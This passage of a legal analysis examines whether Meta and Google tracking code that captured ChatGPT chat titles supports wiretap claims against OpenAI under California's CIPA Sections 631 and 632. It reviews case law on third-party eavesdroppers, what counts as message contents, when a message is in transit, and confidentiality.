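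Suppose a shop hires a company to run its online chat. If the company only stores the messages and shows them to the shop, and its contract forbids anything else, it is probably an insider under both tests. If the contract allows the company to train its own software on the messages, but the company hasn't done so, it is still an insider under the extension test but an outsider under the capability test. Once it starts training on the messages, it is an outsider under both.

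*Javier* is the more persuasive interpretation of the text, since the reading clause doesn't mention why the reader wants the information. But the clause doesn't mention capability either. If the listener's plans were irrelevant in *Ribas*, it is hard to see why it should matter what a supplier could do with the information, and a few judges have asked only whether the supplier is a separate company. That rule would be easy to apply, but it could make many ordinary software suppliers criminally liable. The capability test looks like a compromise between that result and *Graham*.

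Plaintiffs still have to support an allegation of capability with facts. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge adopted the test in 2023 but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Salesforce could use chats for anything except serving its client. They amended their complaint to describe how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats, and in 2024 the same judge held that this was enough. Plaintiffs often take such details from a supplier's own publications. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound, whose voice software answers calls to Chipotle restaurants. The plaintiff quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company uses conversations to improve its own services.

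### Meta and Google under the two tests

Couture's lawyers make similar allegations about Meta. They cite a help page where Meta says it uses people's actions on websites to choose who sees an ad. They also allege that the Pixel lets Meta put a website's visitors into groups that other advertisers can target. If Meta did this with chat titles, it used them for customers other than OpenAI and would be an outsider under either test.

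These allegations mostly describe what Meta does with Pixel data in general. Couture doesn't give an example of a chat title that led to an advertisement. The paragraph about other advertisers refers to "the conditions about which users took actions", wording that seems to fit a lawsuit against a hospital better. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), a judge found similar allegations about a chat supplier too "generalized and vague". Still, advertising is Meta's main business, and it is plausible that the company can use data from its own advertising tool.

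The case against Google is weaker because much of what the complaint describes is a service for OpenAI. Google Analytics produces reports for a site's operator, and its remarketing feature helps the operator advertise to past visitors. A judge who follows *Graham* could compare these services to FullStory's recordings. The recorded message went to a Google Ads address, but measuring how well OpenAI's own advertisements worked would also be a service for OpenAI.

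Couture's best answer is her allegation that Google matches users' hashed email addresses to its existing advertising profiles and adds the data to its own datasets. Under the capability test, the outcome may depend on Google's contract and the settings OpenAI chose. If these barred Google from using the data for itself, OpenAI would have a good argument that Google was only a tool. Couture needs to win on only one of the two companies, since OpenAI's help to either would be enough.

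Recent decisions in Huff's district favor Couture. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that in *Valencia v. Invoca* (November 2025), a judge there adopted the capability test while acknowledging that courts are split. Invoca's software recorded customers' calls to a business and used AI to turn them into searchable transcripts and reports. The plaintiff alleged that Invoca could use the calls for its own purposes and did.

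The Southern District of California's *Jones v. Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2024) is closer to Couture's case in one respect, because the defendant was the website's operator, Peloton, and the alleged eavesdropper was the supplier of its AI chat software. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (2024), the judge held that the supplier was "more than a mere 'extension'" of Peloton and let the aiding claim proceed. Baker McKenzie's *California court decision a reminder to review website privacy practices* (2024) reports that in *Esparza v. Kohl's* (2024), another judge in the district allowed CIPA claims over a website's chat feature but dismissed the constitutional privacy and intrusion claims.

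Google has already lost a motion under the capability test, in *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025). A judge in Northern California allowed claims over Google's AI voice products because the company had the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The case concerned a different product, so it doesn't settle what Google could do with data from ChatGPT.

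### Pizza orders and meeting notes

*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the Northern District of California, contains the fullest discussion of the tests in an AI case. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. A voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card number. She alleged that she had unknowingly been talking to an AI assistant run by ConverseNow, which recorded the call on its own servers.

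ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's. Judge Susan Illston disagreed in August 2025 and adopted the capability test. On its website, ConverseNow described a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of calls, and in its privacy policy it said it used the information to improve its products and advertisements. Illston contrasted these facts with *Graham*, where the plaintiffs had not alleged that the supplier used the data itself. Her ruling would probably have been the same under the extension test.

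The other AI ruling came a year later, in *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter sells a notetaker that joins online meetings, records them and transcribes them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, the plaintiffs allege that only the account holder agreed to this and that Otter also trained its AI models on the recordings. Otter argued that it was a service provider working for the people in the meeting.

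Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap claims against Otter.ai proceed in August 2026, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) says the court held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes the ruling more cautiously, saying Lee found that the alleged facts, which Otter can still dispute, made it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes.

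Both rulings are useful to Couture because they concern an alleged outsider listening to a conversation between other people. That outsider was an AI company in each case, but on ChatGPT.com the AI company is the one the user meant to talk to. If OpenAI trains its models on chats, the reasoning in *Otter* does not make OpenAI an eavesdropper. The companies in Otter's position are Meta and Google, and the comparable allegation is that they used chat titles for advertising. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, accordingly sees both clues and complications in the ruling for courts considering claims against ChatGPT and Grok.

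Couture's facts are stronger than those in *Otter* in one respect, because a website visitor cannot see the Meta Pixel at work, while Otter "at least sends a visible bot into the meeting", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*. But ConverseNow and Otter allegedly captured whole conversations, and Couture's case is weaker on this point because the recordings show only titles, which may not count as the contents of a message. Illston also distinguished her case from those about online chat, where it is less obvious that the outsider acquires a message in real time.

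### What a helper must know or intend

The tapping clause applies to someone who acts "intentionally" and the reading clause to someone who acts "willfully". The helping clause has no such word, so it is unclear what OpenAI had to know to be liable under it.

In *Taylor*, Illston addressed only the eavesdropper's state of mind. She applied the federal standard, which requires a person to act deliberately and not by accident or mistake. On the facts alleged, ConverseNow met that standard because it had contracted with restaurants and tailored its software to Domino's systems. She also explained that the capability test does not require an intent to use the data, although the plaintiff must still show an intent to intercept.

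Meta and Google designed their scripts to collect page titles, which helps Couture. OpenAI could respond that the scripts collect titles on every website, and that neither company intended to learn the topics of private conversations.

Bursor & Fisher allege that OpenAI "intended to help Meta and Google learn some meaning of the content" of users' queries. Under *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, judges should disregard that kind of conclusion without supporting facts. The supporting facts here are that OpenAI chose to install the Pixel and used Google Analytics for marketing, advertising and analytics. Those facts are enough if a helper only has to install the code deliberately. They may not be enough if OpenAI also had to know that the page titles would reveal what people were chatting about, and they are far from enough if it had to want Meta and Google to find out.

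California's ordinary rule for criminal accomplices is close to the strictest of these. Under *People v. Beeman* (1984), an accomplice must know of the other person's criminal purpose and intend to assist it. OpenAI has a good argument for applying that rule because Section 631 is a criminal statute. Couture can reply that the helping clause also covers a person who "employs" an eavesdropper or agrees with one, which suggests that the legislature wanted to cover an eavesdropper's customers as well as its accomplices.

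A judge in Northern California raised a related doubt in *John Does 1-5*, a class action over tracking code on the website and apps of the health care company Kaiser. Reviewing a proposed settlement, the judge said it was "not clear" that Kaiser had allowed the code for the benefit of third parties, and counted this among the risks of continuing the case. OpenAI could similarly say that it installed the trackers to measure its own marketing, but a company with that motive can still knowingly help someone else.

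Couture's position would be much stronger if discovery showed that OpenAI employees knew Meta was receiving chat titles and left the code running. OpenAI eventually removed the trackers that collected titles, and its internal messages about that decision may be the best evidence of what it knew.

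## Whether a chat title is message contents read in transit

Even if Meta and Google count as outsiders, Couture still has to show what they learned about her chats and when, because the reading clause of Section 631 protects the contents of a message while it is in transit. ECPA also protects contents, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that intercepting an electronic message means acquiring it during transmission, not while it is in storage.

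Couture probably has the better argument that most chat titles are contents. It is harder for her to show that they were read in transit, because ChatGPT can't write a title until it has received the user's prompt.

### Contents and data about a message

18 U.S.C. section 2510(8) defines the contents of a communication as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that ...". The Ninth Circuit gives "contents" the same meaning under CIPA.

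*In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014) is the leading case on what falls outside that definition. Facebook users complained that when they clicked on an advertisement or a game, their browsers passed on a "referer header", the part of a web request that gives the address of the page the user came from. The address could include the user's Facebook ID. The Ninth Circuit held that neither the ID nor the address was contents. It limited the word to the message that someone intends to convey, and excluded "record information" about the message, which computers generate while carrying it. The users pointed out that an advertiser could use the ID to look up their profiles, but the judges didn't think this made the ID a message.

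The court left open the possibility that a web address counts as message contents when it contains a user's own words. A search engine often puts a query into the address of its results page, so a company that receives the address also receives the query.

Later judges went further and treated descriptive addresses as contents even without a search term. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), a woman had visited the website of a company that treats eating disorders, and the Meta Pixel had reported the addresses of the pages she opened. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that these addresses were contents as a matter of law because they showed that she had researched anorexia, explored treatment options and locations, and clicked through to a self-assessment form.

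Judge Susan Illston, who decided *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, reached a similar result in *Krzyzek v. OpenX* in January 2026. OpenX is a data broker whose pixel allegedly followed people across many websites. According to National Law Review's *CROSS SITE TRACKING SURVIVES* (2026), the web addresses it allegedly collected included the full titles of articles people read. Illston rejected OpenX's argument that the plaintiffs should have identified the specific addresses they had visited. Both points help Couture, because an article title in a web address differs very little from a chat title in its own field, and her original complaint did not quote any of her queries.

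In *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (June 2025), the Ninth Circuit returned to the distinction between a message and data about it. A shopper had sued the department store over software that recorded visits to its website. The software allegedly captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and page addresses, as the National Law Review explains, and a judge in Huff's district had held that these details were not contents. On appeal, Bloomingdale's argued that the software masked text fields so that the software's supplier could not see what shoppers typed, according to Proskauer, a law firm. The three appeals judges revived the claim, holding that the shopper had alleged the capture of contents in real time, and not only of the "characteristics" of her communications.

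*Mikulsky* gives Couture only limited support. The decision is unpublished, it discusses Section 631 in a single paragraph, and the judges did not identify which of the captured details were contents. Keystrokes are also much easier to classify as contents than chat titles are.

*Mikulsky* does weaken one of OpenAI's other arguments, though. Judge Bybee joined that ruling, which let a claim over a store's website proceed under the reading clause. Nineteen days later, he suggested in his *Gutierrez* footnote that all of Section 631(a) was about telephone conversations.

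### A repeated prompt, a summary and an identifier

How these rules apply to ChatGPT depends on what the tracking code sent. Suppose a user types "symptoms of bipolar disorder" and the chat is titled "Symptoms of Bipolar Disorder". The title repeats the user's words, so a company that receives it learns what the user asked. The title is like the search query that the Ninth Circuit set apart in *Zynga*, and it should count as contents wherever in the message it appears.

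Suppose another user writes four paragraphs about missed mortgage payments, and the title is "Options to Avoid Foreclosure". OpenAI has a credible argument that this title is record information rather than message contents. The user did not write the title or intend to convey it to anyone. OpenAI's software generated it in the course of the conversation, which is close to how the Ninth Circuit described record information.

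The chat title still doesn't seem to belong in the same category as a Facebook ID. The federal definition of contents covers "any information concerning" the meaning of a message, which is broad enough to include a summary. If a telephone operator listened to a call and told a neighbor that the callers were discussing a foreclosure, the neighbor would learn the substance of the call without hearing it. OpenAI also sends the title to the user, so the title is part of OpenAI's side of the conversation.

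A detail in *Eating Recovery Center* supports Couture. The Pixel's data showed that the woman had clicked a button marked "For Me" but did not include the question on the page, which asked whom she was seeking help for. The company argued that an answer without its question meant nothing. Chhabria thought the answer alone was probably contents, though he didn't need to decide. A chat title like "Options to Avoid Foreclosure" is much easier to understand on its own than "For Me".

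Some titles convey less, such as "Help With an Email," which describes a task but almost nothing about the email. A judge could reasonably decide that this title is contents under the broad definition or that it is too general to qualify. Whether a title counts as contents may therefore vary from one chat to another, even for the same user.

OpenAI has the easiest case if Meta and Google received only a chat identifier. Couture would then probably lose on contents under *Zynga*, because the identifier doesn't reveal the chat's subject. Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT exposed a chat identifier but no words from the prompt. The Facebook cookies and the hashed email address can show who was chatting, which makes the disclosure of a title more harmful, but they don't help Couture prove contents because they don't show what the chat was about.

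A web address that opens a whole conversation is harder to classify. Anyone who receives it can read the conversation, but in *Zynga* the ability to look up a profile was not enough to make the disclosed information message contents. The question is easier for ChatGPT because only the owner could open an unshared chat.

### Copying a message as it is sent

Plaintiffs in tracking cases compare the browser's second message to a telephone tap because it copies part of the visitor's request to the website and is sent at almost the same moment. In the *Internet Tracking Litigation*, the plaintiffs described this as a separate but simultaneous channel to Facebook.

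On this theory, copying the information is itself the interception, so it doesn't matter when the tracking company looks at it. Some judges have accepted this, including one in Huff's district, in *Esparza v. UAG Escondido* (2024). A practical argument for it is that an internet message usually arrives in a fraction of a second. If an eavesdropper had to understand a message within that time, hardly anyone could violate the reading clause online.

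The clause doesn't mention copying. It applies to someone who "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn" the contents of a message "while the same is in transit". Someone who photographs a letter at the post office and reads the photograph at home has intercepted the letter, but it is less clear whether they have read it in transit.

Unlike Section 631, ECPA covers acquiring the contents of a message even if no one reads them, which could matter to Couture. A tracking company that acquired a chat title during transmission and never looked at it could still have intercepted it. OpenAI could therefore win on Section 631's reading requirement and still face the federal count, although judges often analyze the two together, as Illston did in *Krzyzek*.

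*Internet Tracking Litigation* also does not settle the question, though it is binding and involved similar technology. The Ninth Circuit decided that Facebook was not a party to the communications and declined to consider whether the plaintiffs had adequately alleged the other elements.

### Recording without reading in *Torres*

Two federal judges in Northern California rejected the copying theory in 2025 after the parties had gathered evidence. Judge Charles Breyer (2025) did so first, in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.*, a class action over an online form for life insurance quotes. The form asked about medical history, among other things. Prudential used TrustedForm, a product from the software company ActiveProspect, to record how people filled it in.

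The recording worked as follows:

1. Code in the page detected clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes.
2. The software put some entries, such as email addresses, into a standard format and hashed them.
3. It encrypted the record and sent it to ActiveProspect's servers, which stored it as a series of events.
4. Prudential could later retrieve the record and watch a reconstruction of the visit.

A few ActiveProspect employees could also open the recordings, and the evidence showed that they did so only to help customers with problems. That was enough for Breyer to leave open whether ActiveProspect was an outsider under the capability test. But he held that capability was irrelevant to whether the company had read anything in transit. To prove that, the plaintiffs needed evidence of what ActiveProspect had done.

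Breyer, like other judges, understood reading to require "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a message. Nobody at ActiveProspect had made such an effort before the data was in storage. The events were not readable until the servers had reassembled them, and the reassembly was mechanical. Because ActiveProspect had not violated the statute, Prudential had not helped it do so.

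The plaintiffs also argued that the software had to read email addresses in order to hash them. Breyer answered that hashing follows fixed rules and requires no understanding of the text. If Huff agrees, Couture can't treat the hashing of her email address as an example of Google reading her messages.

Mayer Brown went too far in writing that Breyer had rejected the theory that third-party cookies can support a Section 631 claim. TrustedForm was recording software, and Breyer said that CIPA "remains perfectly viable" for internet communications. He gave two examples of claims that had survived motions to dismiss. In one, Facebook allegedly turned browsing data into personal profiles. In the other, Google allegedly read Gmail messages in transit to choose related advertisements.

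Couture's allegations are closer to those examples than to *Torres*. She says that Meta and Google used chat titles for their own advertising businesses, whereas ActiveProspect apparently didn't interpret the data at all. However, Breyer distinguished Facebook from ActiveProspect by what each did with its data, and a company can build a profile long after the data has arrived. His distinction explains why Facebook's conduct counted as reading, but not why it counted as reading in transit.

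### The Meta Pixel in *Eating Recovery Center*

Six months later, Chhabria had to decide the same question about the Meta Pixel itself. The facts were sympathetic to the plaintiff. Eating Recovery Center had used the standard version of the Pixel from 2019 to 2024, while its website promised visitors that their communications were "100% confidential". The plaintiff, who sued as Jane Doe, was diagnosed with anorexia in 2021. She visited the site in June 2022 and that same day began seeing Facebook ads from Eating Recovery Center and other mental health services.

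Meta's representative testified that the company filtered web addresses before storing them, to remove information it did not want to keep. Doe argued that this filtering counted as reading and that her communication remained in transit until Meta logged it.

Chhabria rejected the argument because he thought automatic filtering was more like sorting mail than reading it. He also held that the filtering happened too late. The parties agreed that data left for Meta about 0.2 seconds after the visitor's action went to the website. The encrypted data traveled in packets, which Meta had to receive and reassemble before it could filter anything. By then, Doe's communication had reached Eating Recovery Center. In Chhabria's view, a message is in transit only on its way from the sender to the intended recipient, so the time it spends in Meta's systems afterward isn't part of transit.

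He admitted this was a strange result. Meta does the same thing whether it receives the data a second before the website or a second after, and a visitor has no reason to care which comes first. But he thought the words "in transit" were clear enough to require that result.

Doe had a better argument, which Chhabria had raised at the hearing. Section 631 also covers anyone who "attempts" to learn the contents of a message while it is in transit, and a company that copies a message to learn its meaning later may have already begun that attempt. Chhabria called this reading plausible but rejected it, partly because Section 632 already forbids recording confidential communications. He reasoned that if Section 631 covered interception and recording too, Section 632 would be redundant on the internet.

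This reasoning about Section 632 is not very convincing. Section 632 can apply to participants who secretly record their own conversations, while Section 631 applies only to outsiders and those who help them. A website that recorded its own confidential chats might therefore violate Section 632 but not Section 631. The two sections would overlap under Doe's reading, but Section 632 would not be redundant.

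The reading clause also covers a message that "is being sent from, or received at any place within this state", a phrase Chhabria quoted but did not analyze. Couture could argue that the legislature protected messages during receipt as well as in transit. That would slightly lengthen the period in which reading a message could violate the clause, but she would still have to show that Meta or Google read something, or tried to, while OpenAI or the user was receiving the message.

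### The rule of lenity

Chhabria's more important reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor so that people can tell in advance what is a crime. Doe's suit against Eating Recovery Center was civil, but the same words define the crime and the civil claim, and the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a civil case in *Harrott v. County of Kings* (2001). Chhabria added that California courts also narrowly interpret laws that impose punitive civil penalties, as CIPA does.

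He called the language of CIPA "a total mess" and said he had reached his conclusion "without a great deal of confidence". He wrote that until the legislature rewrites the statute, courts should generally choose the narrower meaning where CIPA is ambiguous.

Lenity is a good argument for OpenAI, but Couture has a good answer to it. CIPA is part of the California Penal Code, and section 4 of that code rejects the common-law practice of interpreting criminal statutes strictly. California courts have reconciled section 4 with lenity by treating lenity as a tiebreaker. In *People v. Avery* (2002), the state supreme court said that lenity applies only when two reasonable interpretations are about equally strong. Couture can argue that the interpretations here are not, since CIPA's stated purpose is to protect privacy against new devices. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that several federal courts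 have declined to apply lenity in CIPA cases.

Chhabria's request to the legislature produced only a narrow response, SB 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The bill did not change the words "in transit" in Section 631. From 2027, only the attorney general can bring claims against website and app operators under Section 638.51, the pen register provision (Rijo, 2026, *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit*). The change includes pending cases. Newsom urged lawmakers to keep working on limits for other tracking claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*.

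### Rulings that point the other way

Neither *Torres* nor *Eating Recovery Center* binds Huff, and other judges have continued to allow similar claims to proceed. In *Krzyzek*, decided in the same district three months after Chhabria's ruling, OpenX argued that it collected its data only after people's communications had reached the websites, but Illston found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged interception in real time. According to the National Law Review, the complaint described in detail how the pixel worked and alleged that collection began "within seconds" of a person reaching a website. Illston contrasted this with an earlier case in which someone had opened emails already in the recipient's account. Bloomberg Law's *OpenX Technologies Consumer Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2026) confirms that the CIPA and ECPA claims survived.

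The "within seconds" standard in *Krzyzek* is generous. Meta's filtering in *Eating Recovery Center* would easily have met it, yet a delay of 0.2 seconds was part of why the plaintiff in that case lost. The two rulings are consistent only in that Illston was judging allegations and Chhabria was judging evidence. They seem to rest on different readings of the statute.

In another California ruling, a federal judge refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against a chain of laser hair removal clinics that had allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports that the judge thought it plausible that someone had read the plaintiff's communications in transit.

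A decision from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, favors OpenAI more than either *Torres* or *Eating Recovery Center* does. Judge Patty Shwartz (2025) wrote for the panel in *Angela Cole v. Quest Diagnostics Inc.*, a CIPA case about the Meta Pixel on the websites of Quest, a medical laboratory company. The plaintiffs alleged that each visitor's browser had sent Facebook "a separate message" while it communicated with Quest. The panel held that this made Facebook a participant in its own conversation with the browser, not an eavesdropper, so the court did not have to decide what was in transit or when.

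The case closely resembles Couture's. The Quest plaintiffs alleged that the company "aided, agreed with, and conspired with" Facebook, the same words Bursor & Fisher use about OpenAI. They also alleged that the Pixel sent web page titles, but Shwartz did not decide whether a title counts as contents.

Huff can't follow *Cole*, because the Ninth Circuit rejected its central point in the *Internet Tracking Litigation*. A 2015 Third Circuit decision about Google's cookies bound Shwartz to the opposite view, and her own opinion is not precedential. In *Third Circuit Rejects a Meta Pixels Case*, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted the result. He wrote that if simultaneously sending a message to an undisclosed listener isn't eavesdropping, he wasn't sure what is. He seems right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Shwartz described the technology accurately.

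The Ninth Circuit still applies the party exception in some cases involving browsers. According to the law firm Covington, the court upheld the dismissal of CIPA and ECPA claims in *Karwowski v. Gen Digital* in October 2025. The defendant owned a cybersecurity browser extension that had allegedly intercepted users' communications with search engines. OpenAI may cite the case, though ChatGPT's users, unlike people who use a browser extension, did not choose the Meta Pixel.

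None of these rulings binds Huff on the in-transit requirement. *Mikulsky* and *Gutierrez* are unpublished, and searches up to December 6, 2026 found no later Ninth Circuit decision on that requirement.

### When a chat title leaves the browser

ChatGPT's titles make the timing problem harder than it was in *Eating Recovery Center*. When a visitor clicked a link on that company's website, the Pixel could report the click almost immediately. A new ChatGPT conversation has no title to report until OpenAI has received the prompt. If "in transit" means on the way from sender to intended recipient, the prompt is always out of transit by the time Meta or Google receives the title.

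Couture could argue that the relevant message is the title itself, which OpenAI sends to the user. But the script reads the title after it, too, has arrived in the user's browser.

Her best response may be that the title also describes ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT displays a long answer piece by piece as it writes it, which can take many seconds. If a user asks for a detailed plan to leave an abusive partner, the title might reach Meta while most of the plan is still on its way to the user. Meta would then have information about the substance of a message that was in transit in the ordinary sense. Eating Recovery Center's visitors sent short requests that arrived almost at once, so Chhabria did not have to consider this situation.

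The argument works only for answers that take longer to arrive than the title takes to reach Meta, and Couture would still need to show that Meta did something with the title before the answer finished arriving. A one-line answer about a football game would probably arrive in full before the title reached Meta.

Later prompts in the same conversation raise a different issue because the title is already in the browser tab when the user types them, so the tracking code could send the title and the new prompt at the same moment. The title "Filing for Divorce" reveals something about both the first question and a second question about custody, but it doesn't describe a second question about lasagna, even if the two are sent together. A judge could avoid this problem by treating the whole chat as one communication, but then it is hard to say when that communication stops being in transit.

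Couture's position is weakest when a user reopens an old chat. If ChatGPT leaked the title at that point, as the other sites that Bekos and colleagues examined did, the title may have described messages stored weeks earlier. She could argue that the request to open the chat is a new message and that the title shows what the user asked to see, much as a web address shows which article a reader wants. But the request reaches OpenAI before the page loads, so even this argument requires a broad reading of "in transit."

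If Huff follows *Esparza v. UAG Escondido* or *Krzyzek*, most of these distinctions may not matter. For a new conversation, a delay of a second or two would probably be close enough to count as in transit.

### Surviving dismissal and losing later

Couture doesn't need to prove any of this to survive a motion to dismiss. Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta received titles "in real time" and that Meta and Google immediately viewed and processed the data. Huff could accept those allegations as plausible, because Couture can't inspect their servers before discovery.

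OpenAI's best reply at this stage is that the complaint contradicts itself. A judge doesn't have to accept a general statement that something was simultaneous if the specific facts show otherwise, as the Super Bowl example does. Courts do sometimes dismiss these claims early. Breyer notes that in March 2025 a judge in his district dismissed one version of the claim in *R.C. v. Sussex Publishers* because the technology read data only after storing it. In *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation*, which discusses the dismissal of a federal Wiretap Act suit against Blue Shield of California, the consultant Richards argues that pixel complaints tend to oversimplify how browsers work. Bursor & Fisher's claim that the code "duplicates" communications is open to that criticism.

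After discovery, OpenAI could ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge grants it if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors the side that asked. Couture could no longer rely on allegations and would need testimony, documents or technical records.

*Torres* shows that a claim can survive the first stage and fail at the second. The plaintiffs sued in November 2022, and their Section 631 claim survived a motion to dismiss. They then persuaded Breyer to certify a class, but in April 2025 he ruled against them because they had no evidence of reading in transit. Doe's CIPA claim followed the same path and failed two years after she sued. In both cases the plaintiffs plausibly described what the software did, but the engineers' evidence showed that any reading happened after transit.

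Couture would first need to establish the order of events, which the recordings in the complaint don't show. OpenAI's logs could show when a prompt arrived, when its system created the title and when it finished sending the answer. A recording from the browser could show when the title was sent to Meta or Google. Experts could reproduce the sequence on a test account if OpenAI still has the old configuration.

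Meta's or Google's code could handle the title before encryption only inside the browser. On the sites that Bekos and colleagues examined closely, the scripts only copied the title, which does not count as reading it under *Torres*. A script that sorted titles by subject before sending them would be different, because sorting requires some effort to interpret them. Nothing in the complaint suggests that either script did this.

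The last question is what happened on the companies' servers. Meta may have discarded the titles in its filtering, stored them without using them, or analyzed them to choose which advertisements to show a person. Only analyzing them looks much like reading. Analysis by a computer could be enough, since Breyer asked whether ActiveProspect had "used technology" to interpret messages and did not require a person to look at them. But Couture would also need records showing that the analysis happened within seconds. If Meta processed its data in batches overnight, she would probably lose under both 2025 rulings, however much Meta learned from the titles.

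Google may be harder to hold liable on this evidence. If its systems only counted page titles and listed them in reports for OpenAI, the processing would resemble the mechanical reassembly in *Torres*. Couture would need proof that Google interpreted the titles for its own advertising profiles, and that it did so soon enough to count as reading them in transit.

Huff could avoid much of this analysis by accepting the argument about attempts that Chhabria rejected. Couture would then need to show only that Meta or Google captured the titles during transmission and intended to learn from them later. Internal documents about why the companies collect page titles would matter more than the speed of their servers. The federal count requires even less on this point because it depends on when the companies acquired the titles, not on whether anyone read them.

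## Section 632: whether a chat with ChatGPT is a confidential communication

Couture's third count relies on Section 632, which forbids recording a confidential communication. She therefore doesn't have to show that Meta or Google read anything while it was in transit, which is the hardest problem in her second count, under Section 631. But she does have to show that the chats were confidential, which Section 631 doesn't require, and explain why OpenAI is liable for recordings that, by her own account, Meta and Google made.

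### What Section 632 requires

Under the California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024), a plaintiff must prove four things:

1. The communication was confidential.
2. Someone used "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on it or record it.
3. That person acted intentionally.
4. At least one party to the communication did not consent.

The differences from the reading clause of Section 631 help Couture in some places and hurt her in others.

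| | Section 631, reading clause | Section 632 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Any message | Confidential communications |
| What it forbids | Reading a message, or trying to read it or learn its meaning | Eavesdropping or recording |
| In-transit requirement | Yes | No |
| Means | A machine or instrument, "or in any other manner" | An electronic amplifying or recording device |
| Who can violate it | Outsiders | Outsiders, and participants who record secretly |
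| Helpers | A separate clause covers them | No clause mentions them |

*Torres* illustrates why the second row matters. The plaintiffs lost under Section 631 because ActiveProspect had recorded their entries without reading them while they were in transit, but Section 632 prohibits the recording itself.

Section 632 defines a confidential communication as any communication in circumstances that reasonably indicate that a party wants to keep it between the parties. The definition excludes communications made in public gatherings, open government proceedings and any other situation in which the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. The dispute over ChatGPT is mostly about that last exclusion.

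### The test from *Flanagan v. Flanagan*

California's appeals courts once disagreed about what "confidential" means. Some held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. Others also required a reasonable expectation that the other person would not repeat the conversation later. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit predicted that the California Supreme Court would choose the second test.

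It guessed wrong. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for a unanimous court, adopted the first test. The case came from a family dispute over John Flanagan's estate. His wife had connected a voice-activated recorder to the telephone and taped his calls with his son Michael. In some of the calls, Michael only asked for directions or confirmed the time of a meeting.

A jury found that 24 of the 27 calls were confidential. An appeals court reduced the number to two because Michael had not shown what was said in the others, so he could not show that anyone expected it to stay secret. Kennard sent the case back because she read the statute as protecting a conversation from an unannounced listener, whether or not its subject is secret.

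That rule helps Couture because a question about the Super Bowl can be as confidential as a question about an illness, if the user reasonably expects that no one is listening or recording. Bursor & Fisher wrote in the original complaint that users expected confidentiality partly because of "the protected nature of the information at issue". Under *Flanagan*, they don't have to prove that the information was sensitive, although sensitivity may make the expectation of privacy easier to believe.

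### Why courts doubt that internet messages are confidential

Many judges presume that written internet messages, such as emails and chats, aren't confidential under Section 632, because the recipient gets a copy that they can save, print or forward. A telephone call, by contrast, leaves no record unless someone makes one.

In *People v. Nakai* (2010), a man had sent sexual messages through Yahoo's chat service to an adult posing as a young girl. A state appeals court held that the messages were not confidential, partly because Yahoo warned users that chats could be saved and printed. Federal judges then dismissed Section 632 claims over Google's scanning of email, in the *Gmail Litigation* (2013), and over Facebook's scanning of private messages, in *Campbell v. Facebook* (2014). Section 631 claims continued in both cases, so Couture could lose her third count without losing her second.

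The presumption has two justifications. The one that fits well with *Flanagan* is that the sender knows a recording exists, because the message is a recording. The test in *Flanagan* is whether a party expects the conversation not to be recorded, and someone who sends an email can hardly expect that. The other justification, which some judges give, is that the recipient can easily share a written message. It fits less well because a person on the telephone can also repeat what they hear, and Kennard held that this possibility does not make a call any less confidential.

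Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption, usually by pointing to something the company told them. In *Brown v. Google*, users of private browsing modes sued Google for collecting data about their visits to websites. They relied on Google's descriptions of private browsing, and their Section 632 claim survived a motion to dismiss and a motion for summary judgment. In *Rodriguez v. Google* (2021), which concerned data Google collected through other companies' apps, the judge dismissed the Section 632 claim because the plaintiffs had not described circumstances specific enough to rebut the presumption.

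Couture therefore needs to show more than a general feeling that chats are private. She tries to do this in her amended complaint by citing OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health and money questions. OpenAI can respond by citing its terms and privacy policy, which its consent defense also depends on.

### The verdict against Meta over the Flo app

The most important Section 632 case about tracking code went to trial in San Francisco in July 2025. Users of the Flo period-tracking app had sued Flo, Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence when he upheld the verdict in *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* (2025).

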